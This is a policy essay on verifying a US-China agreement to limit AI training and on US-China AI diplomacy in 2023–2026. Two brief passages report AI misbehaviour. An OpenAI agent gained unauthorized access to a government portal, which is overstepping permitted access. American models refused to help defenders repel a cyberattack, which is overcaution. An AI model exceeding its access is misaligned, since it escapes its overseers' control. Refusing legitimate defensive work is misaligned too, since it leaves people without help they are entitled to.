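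Having few producers also helped with CFCs, but the largest producer had a substitute to sell. A company whose business depends on training better models has no obvious substitute. It might accept a cap that kept competitors from overtaking it, while companies further behind, including most Chinese ones, would have reason to oppose it. Civilian ownership may at least make inspections less dangerous, since Coe and Vaynman expect fewer military secrets at commercial sites. That advantage shrinks when an army or intelligence service rents space in the same data center.

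## What can be verified, and how motives change what must be checked

An AI agreement could limit chips and data centers, which outsiders can count. It is much harder to tell from outside what a chip is computing or what a finished model can do. To check either, the two governments have to give each other access, and how much access each needs depends partly on why the other signed.

### What an inspector can count

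| Object | How an outsider can observe it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records; counts on site | Who holds chips sold before the agreement |
| Data centers | Satellite images and building permits | Small sites, which look like ordinary buildings |
| Power use | Utility records; meters on site | Whether a steady load comes from AI or from, say, a smelter |
| Training runs | Declarations, inspectors and devices inside the data center | Runs at undeclared sites |
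| Deployed models | Questions from anyone with an account | Models that the owner keeps in-house |

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and track it to its buyer.

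Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites is the first task to fail as the permitted amount of computing falls. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located only 15% in particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

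Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site would be harder to find if a government tried to hide it.

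### How many chips it takes to break a limit

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The time that a group of chips needs to reach this limit is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 H100s together perform 4×10¹⁷. They reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

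| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 5×10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Nearly 5 months |

These times are based on chips running at about 40% of their maximum speed in a common number format. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need only about two years if they used a less precise format and ran at 50% of their maximum speed.

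Satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more chips. A site with 10,000 chips could perform just under 10²⁶ operations in nine months, which Epoch AI thinks is the longest training run that makes economic sense. Satellites alone could therefore verify compliance with a limit of about 10²⁶ operations, but not one much lower. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, and a developer could exceed it within a month in a building that attracts no attention. To detect this, inspectors would need sales records, informants and access to buildings. The four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that name a limit range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so they require very different amounts of inspection.

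Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. The table applies that rate to a model that initially takes 10²⁴ operations to train.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
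| 1 | 3.3×10²³ | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1×10²³ | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7×10²² | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2×10²² | 12 |
| 5 | 4.1×10²¹ | 4 |

After four years the run would need only 12 chips, fewer than the 16 that anyone could keep without monitoring under MIRI's draft. Developers who obeyed the limit would also advance, and after three years a legal run would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7×10²⁵ operations at the start. In practice, the operations needed for a given capability would fall less steadily than this. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut them by a factor of about seven.

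The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to look for ever smaller sites. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments could check compliance with such restrictions. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the chips and the people. The paper also expects AI to take over much of this research, and monitoring the people would then reveal less.

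### Six ways to check how a country uses its chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and rule out undeclared work at both known and hidden data centers. The paper covers the use of thousands of chips over several months and describes six "layers" of checks. Each layer, if complete, could verify an agreement alone, so a government that distrusts one could rely on the others.

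| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | A supplier may have tampered with the chip, and older chips may need replacing | Some features are common; secure versions need research |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Designs |
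| Analog sensors | Meters show how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work | Both sides must trust the computers that do the rerunning | Laboratory tests of sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Employees may lie successfully | Could start soon |
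| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the three technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress. Several tests and designs from 2026 show how far that research has come.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop to the newest data center models, and built a program that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The program used no information about the model or its data, which should make it easier for a company to accept. It misclassified about 3% of other work as training,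 so inspectors would have to look into some 300 false alarms for every 10,000 jobs that were not training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases of disguised training. An operator who controls the software can also falsify the readings, so the method needs chips with tamper-proof reporting.

**Sensors on the power cable.** Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. During training, a chip regularly stops to update the model's parameters, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the current. From a five-second recording, they could distinguish between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%, so even a successful cheater would lose time. But they tested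 only one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, and inspectors would probably have to stay on site. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), compares the current with separate recordings of the work that the operator has declared.

**A recorder at the data center's exit.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that makes a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data center. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints. They can later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

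1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A proposed device would split beams of light so that each side can observe the same signals with its own equipment, and neither has to trust a processor that the other built. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration model of the device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data center, but it could not directly stop the work or find undeclared sites.

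Governments that cannot wait for such devices could send more inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the technical methods it examined needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace them. For example, inspectors could immediately start locating chips by counting them and installing cameras, whereas a chip that proves its location remotely would need a secret digital key that its owner cannot extract.

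Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, since sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. This would require only small changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code.

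If an agreement limited what models can do instead of how much computing power they take, inspectors would have to test the models. Secure hardware could show that the model being tested is the one the company uses, but Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is too immature to establish many important properties.

### Two full designs

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives the United States and China joint control of the agreement, with a veto for each. Its main rules are:

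- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or add more than 10²³ to an existing one.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who examine the code and data on site.
- Within 120 days, countries must move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities.
- Operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

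Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the training limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Private companies could also keep their chips. The rule on switching off chips compensates for unfinished monitoring technology, because it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to tell what it is computing. The rule also makes the agreement more expensive, since poor monitoring would leave valuable hardware idle.

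Plan A is the proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project present as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, explains how it would work. The United States and China would take joint control of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that each side can audit. Preparing the monitoring equipment would take one to two years. Training would then continue under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, with a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

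The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count a million chips as missing, about 5% of the total, but they worked from public information, whereas governments could demand customer records. China has about 11% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so hiding 1.5% of its share would still give it about 28,000 hidden H100-equivalents. If China could connect them, they would reach MIRI's limit in about a day and match Grok 4's training run in 17 months.

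Plan A can tolerate this because the AI Futures Project calculates that such a small project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would leave far more time to respond than in any of Gan's examples. That time would shrink if algorithms improved faster than expected. Astral Codex Ten concedes that no such deal can work once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model.

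The two designs also rest on different assumptions about motives. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI, but they note that others may support one for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment. Plan A assumes that China would sign both because it shares some of the American fears and because it is losing the race and would therefore find an enforced tie attractive. Lao Mein, by contrast, expected China to refuse a tie because it was behind.

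Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but gives neither state a reason to remain in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also notes that many of the systems Plan A needs do not exist yet. Monitoring does give a state some reason to stay, because it shows that the rival is complying, but only if the state still wants mutual restraint.

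### How motives change what inspectors must check

Limits on public chatbots are the easiest to verify. American officials could put thousands of questions to a Chinese chatbot, much as China's own regulators do before launch, and Chinese officials could test American chatbots the same way. Both would need accounts but not access to a data center. If the two countries agreed, for example, that public models must refuse to help with attacks on hospitals, each could test the other's products every week.

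Verifying a limit on training requires access to laboratories, because a laboratory can train a powerful model and never release it. If both governments fear losing control of AI, each has its own reason to look for secret projects at home, which would endanger it as much as projects abroad. Foreign inspectors would then be checking a search already under way. A government that fears only what its public reads and hears has no such reason, because a model that stays inside a military laboratory does not threaten its control of information and may strengthen its army. Its officials would have little interest in finding secret projects and might be running some themselves, so foreign inspectors would have to find them without the government's help.

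The same is true of an American government that signed an agreement to calm voters worried about jobs or electricity, so Chinese inspectors would also need access to American military sites.

Military sites are also where governments are least willing to admit inspectors, who might learn secrets useful in an attack. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. MIRI's draft allows for this secrecy by relying more on automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less access at sensitive facilities. This may be a reasonable compromise if both governments fear AI, but if one does not, it weakens inspection at the sites where cheating is most likely.

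Such a partner needs the closest monitoring but may be the least willing to accept it or pay for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that states are less likely to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security is a low priority for them. In Gan's model, too, a country will not spend more on monitoring than the pause is worth to it.

Motives affect some layers of verification more than others. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, but they depend on people who think a violation is worth reporting. A Chinese engineer who shares Andrew Yao's fear of deceptive models might report a secret project even if his government saw no danger in it, though at great risk to himself. An American engineer on a classified program could go to prison for talking to Chinese inspectors. Sensors and network taps depend much less on what people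 believe, but they are the least finished. An agreement between governments with different motives would therefore have to wait longer for these devices to be ready, or begin with many chips switched off.

A ruler's fear of losing power could make some verification easier. A ruler who worries that powerful AI could help his opponents wants to know who owns every large group of chips in the country. He therefore has reason to support a chip register and inspections of private companies, and he may enforce them more strictly than a democratic government would. These measures would help to check commercial developers, but not the state's own projects.

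### Who would enforce a treaty inside China

Some treaty proposals leave licensing and inspections to national regulators who are independent of politicians. Critics object that China has no such regulators. The Party can overrule any agency, and enforcement tends to come in campaigns when the leadership demands it. In 2020 the securities regulator stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. An agency that acts on the leadership's concerns in this way could also ignore a violation if told to.

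Local governments are another weak point, because they gain growth and prestige from successful companies and may protect those companies from Beijing's rules. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a leading AI company could likewise delay an inspection or help the company understate its chip use, perhaps without the central government's knowledge. Washington might then mistake a local official's deception for a breakout ordered by Xi Jinping.

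China's civil nuclear industry suggests that a regulator can be effective without being independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities in China under a treaty and works with the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both Chinese agencies belong to ministries under Party leadership, but they have technical expertise, and foreign inspectors can check some of their work. An AI agreement could require similar competence, openness and outside inspection. It could also use the Party's authority, for instance by making central officials responsible for what provinces report.

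China's acceptance of nuclear inspections is only a partial precedent. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to open to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its weapons program remains closed. The arrangement shows that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors where it has little to hide, but it offers much less reassurance when the main concern is secret military work.

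MIRI's draft relies less on national regulators, because inspectors from both countries must approve the larger runs in person. It would still need domestic authorities to find chips and force their owners to move them, which could be difficult in the United States too. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over private chips through eminent domain, its power to seize property for public purposes, but it would have to compensate the owners. Companies could also challenge the seizures in court, which might make the 120-day deadline hard to meet. China could therefore reasonably question whether an American president can carry out an agreement he signs.

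### Technical work that rivals can share

The United States and China could develop verification tools together before they agree on any limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks that such joint research could make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared equipment.

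These risks differ by field. Some safety techniques also make models more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model which answers to prefer. Methods that make a model obey its developer can also help a government control information, so Washington might hesitate to share them even if they posed no military risk. Tests of whether a model can help build chemical or nuclear weapons are sensitive because good test questions can reveal what the experts who wrote them know.

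Bucknall and colleagues find verification methods and shared protocols better suited to cooperation. A power sensor does not improve anyone's AI models, and each side has reason to want equipment that the other cannot rig. Joint development also lets each side inspect the design before relying on it. The two governments would not need to share a fear of AI, since even a government that expected its partner to cheat would want a good way to detect the cheating.

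There are Cold War precedents for technical cooperation between rivals. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control agreements. In the early 1960s the United States also shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

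Export controls could provide another trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly an exported chip answers signals from trusted servers. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. The paper argues that experience with such checks could later help verify an international agreement. But Beijing would see a system that tracks only American chip exports as part of the effort to hold China back, and would have little reason to trust it later. If both countries tested the method on some of their own data centers, they would learn as much about the technology and more about each other's willingness to accept inspection. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

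## The diplomatic record from 2023 to December 2026

Talks between the United States and China have not yet reached the question of inspections. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Later that month, at a summit in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. The public accounts of the main meetings since then are as follows.

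| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | One military use, with no checks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | A government dialogue on AI | None |
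| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | AI must stay under human control | A spoken promise on military use |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI, and it ended without a joint statement. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry reported that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and it repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

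When Biden and Xi met in Lima six months later, both governments published the same commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No other limit on AI appears in both governments' written accounts of their meetings. Both gave up little by making this commitment, since the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022 and China had never announced a plan to let software launch its missiles. Either country may still use AI to analyze warnings or recommend targets, and neither can inspect the other's command system.

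The Lima agreement involved a shared fear, because any nuclear power has reason to dread a launch caused by a software error. Wanting to prevent such a launch is a safety motive.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with leading to the Lima commitment. But Biden left office two months after Lima, and the two governments did not hold formal talks on AI risks again until 2026.

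### Beijing, May 2026

After President Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a government dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef and poultry, but does not mention AI.

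Some news aggregators nevertheless reported that the two countries had signed an AI safety pact. Neither official account supports this, and the White House's account, which included a topic as minor as poultry, would very likely have mentioned a signed pact on AI.

Bessent described talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said they were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit, when he called for a "race to the top" on safety and urged both countries to check the brakes before setting off. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they did not start for about four months.

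### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 20 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), although officials had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. At the New York meeting, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

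Trump's public position was less accommodating. On September 24, hours before his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. Later that day, Xi stood next to Trump and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a longer version of Xi's remarks. In it, Xi called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI and told Trump that the two countries should "not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it, a much warmer statement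 than his post that morning.

The two governments' written accounts of the summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), agree on the substance, which is that the governments are establishing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing promised it "in November". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference in wording does no harm here because neither text sets any limits, but in a treaty "super intelligence" could mean every chatbot or only systems that nobody has built yet.

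Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials could not tell from the published texts whether to use the channel. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, adds that neither side has announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

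A channel also fails if one side does not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries have since agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

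Washington opposed expanding the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most concrete agenda either government had described in public.

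It is uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. On November 17 EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and the governments may count that as the exchange. Bessent later listed the trip's achievements, but in the remarks Reuters reported he did not mention a session in which officials compared testing methods.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed also give few details. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not elaborate, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does not define them either. That report also says the leaders agreed to maintain their tariff truce, whereas Reuters expected them to decide its future in December, so the report is weak evidence of any agreement. On the same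 day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Only Bessent has described the most specific outcome. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human. The difference matters because a drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle would break the broad rule but not the narrow one. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the written statements released after the talks contained no such agreement.

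If Bessent's broad version is right, Trump gave Xi nearly the same assurance on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. It seems more likely that the leaders agreed on a general principle and left their armed forces free to interpret it.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase dates from the Beijing summit, and the two governments define it differently, as the title of a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis noted at the time. In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi uses it to describe the whole relationship, with cooperation as the mainstay and competition kept within limits. Under his definition, American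 chip controls could breach strategic stability.

### Which motives fit the record

Worry that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI is the easiest motive to find on both sides. Bessent gave this as the purpose of the talks in May, and Xi spoke in September of working together to prevent misuse. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned before the May summit that AI was giving non-state actors the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks.

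But a government acting on this worry would have to restrict powerful models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. China is instead offering open models to the developing world. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University cautions that security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models. Open models also have defensive uses. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the UN Security Council that American models had refused to help his staff fight off a cyberattack, so they used an open Chinese one.

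In the Chinese accounts of these meetings, Xi does not ask Washington to limit American models, though he may have done so in private. If AI built abroad threatened the Party's control, as Wentworth claims, Beijing should want fewer downloadable American models. Roytburg reports that one of Xi's main requests in September was looser controls on chips. Looser controls would speed up Chinese AI development and do nothing to slow American development.

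Trade explains much of the timing of the AI talks. The same officials negotiate tariffs and discuss AI, at the same meetings. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* described Beijing as trying to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Friendly talks about AI would help with all of this. The truce may depend on the presidents' next meeting, due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If trade is the main motive, the AI talks should fade if the truce breaks down. If they continued anyway, that would be good evidence of an interest in AI risks independent of trade.

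China also has prestige to gain. Xi's call for human control closely resembled the language speakers had used at the Security Council a day earlier. In July Beijing had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and a reputation for responsibility helps attract members to such a body. Washington also cares about appearances, as its effort to rename the technology shows. But prestige does not explain why Bessent proposed an alert system at a trade meeting while his president was publicly rejecting guardrails.

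Fear of falling behind has most clearly influenced what the governments refused to do. It made Trump reluctant to add guardrails, and he had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, Chinese leaders and state-backed media made the opposite accusation, that his warnings were fearmongering meant to help the United States. Each government therefore suspected that fear of AI was a trick by the other side, which would make an offer to stop training hard to believe.

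### Results without a common fear

In three years, the United States and China have produced a written commitment on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel without published procedures, and a spoken promise about military decisions. None of these restricts AI training, public use, content or hardware.

This is only weak evidence against Wentworth's bargain, because neither government is known to have proposed it. A refusal would have suggested deadlock, but without an offer the record fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well.

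The incident channel is the best example of what rivals can agree on without fearing AI itself. Xiao Qian warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both countries would suffer from the resulting crisis, so each has a reason to explain an accident even if it cares only about its own security. The channel also leaves each government free to develop whatever it likes. But the most dangerous incidents may happen in secret projects, and a government that reported one would reveal the project.

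The partial test ban that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963 came out of years of negotiation and the Cuban missile crisis. Optimists can point out that the two governments had set up their hotline less than two months earlier, in June, but no comparable negotiation accompanies the AI channel.

### Export controls as restraint on a rival

The United States has limited Chinese AI far more through its own rules than through diplomacy. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls limit China's hardware and therefore its AI training, but they do not restrain the United States or require China's consent.

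On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under license. Bessent calls it a second-tier chip, though it matches the H100 in processing speed and has more memory.

American officials give both safety and competitive reasons for the tighter controls. Bessent said that keeping US laboratories ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using. Stopping such attacks can be a safety motive, but a control that applies to all Chinese users, including hospitals and universities, is mainly a way to slow a rival. A spying scandal involving Nvidia may also have influenced the timing, because it came before the tightening and made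 strict chip controls politically attractive.

China also restrains American hardware by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. Chip and electronics makers depend on these minerals, and China dominates their supply. In May it agreed to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about limits on the sale of processing equipment. Both governments use the supply chain to gain an advantage, and neither describes its own restrictions as AI policy.

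The summit went ahead despite the November tightening, and Bessent still returned with a statement on military AI. Beijing evidently wanted the meeting more than it wanted to protest. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. China stayed in the talks despite the pressure, but the pressure did not lead it to limit AI.

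### Whether chips could buy limits

The two governments have bargained over chips before. In July 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. That November China agreed to end its investigations of American semiconductor companies as part of a wider deal in which the United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In these deals the governments traded chips, minerals and tariffs for one another, but not for restraint on AI.

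The new trade institutions are not designed for such a bargain. The Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in May, covers "non-sensitive" goods. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* infers that the two sides have excluded advanced semiconductors, AI, export controls and Taiwan from its discussions. Negotiators who wanted to exchange chips for limits on AI would need another forum or have to leave the matter to the presidents.

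Selling chips in return for an agreement would also weaken that agreement. If Washington sold China 500,000 H200s in return for a cap on training, China's stock of roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents would grow by more than a quarter. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for an H100, the new chips alone could repeat Grok 4's training run in 29 days. Washington could not take the chips back if Beijing then broke the agreement.

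Rented computing power would work better as a reward for compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a reward encourages compliance only if the other state can withdraw it. An American company can see how many chips a customer is using and can cut off access within minutes. A rental offer would therefore give Washington something to withdraw, although Beijing would dislike depending on American goodwill and Chinese developers could keep any models they had already trained. The November restrictions rule out much of this rental, though a president could allow it again as a concession.

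It is also uncertain how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he considers many years behind. He has an interest in presenting the controls as both effective and harmless to Nvidia. But if he is right about the orders, second-tier chips are worth little as a concession. Xi's request for looser controls would then concern better chips or the machines that make them, which Washington is least willing to sell.

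A president who offered China chips in exchange for limits on AI would also have trouble at home. Bessent has had to play down differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, and any sale to China looks worse after a spying scandal. Even if Beijing would accept the trade, it may lie outside the American win-set, Putnam's term for the agreements that could win domestic approval.

### What to seek from the talks

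American writers disagree about whether and how Washington should seek limits now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to obtain them through pressure, and doubts China's record on arms control. Washington can offer to relax its export controls. But as with the 2015 understanding on hacking, Beijing has no reason to make concessions if it believes the pressure will continue whatever it signs.

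Cai Cuihong replies that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She wants shared guardrails instead, beginning with reciprocal exchanges on incident reports and testing methods. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The same objection could apply to inspections if American experts designed all the equipment.

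Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, favor talks without commitments, as does the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The United States gives up little by talking, and officials who know each other can respond faster in a crisis. But such talks cannot stop a race, and they let both governments appear responsible while continuing it. The value of the talks depends on whether they settle practical questions, such as what counts as an incident.

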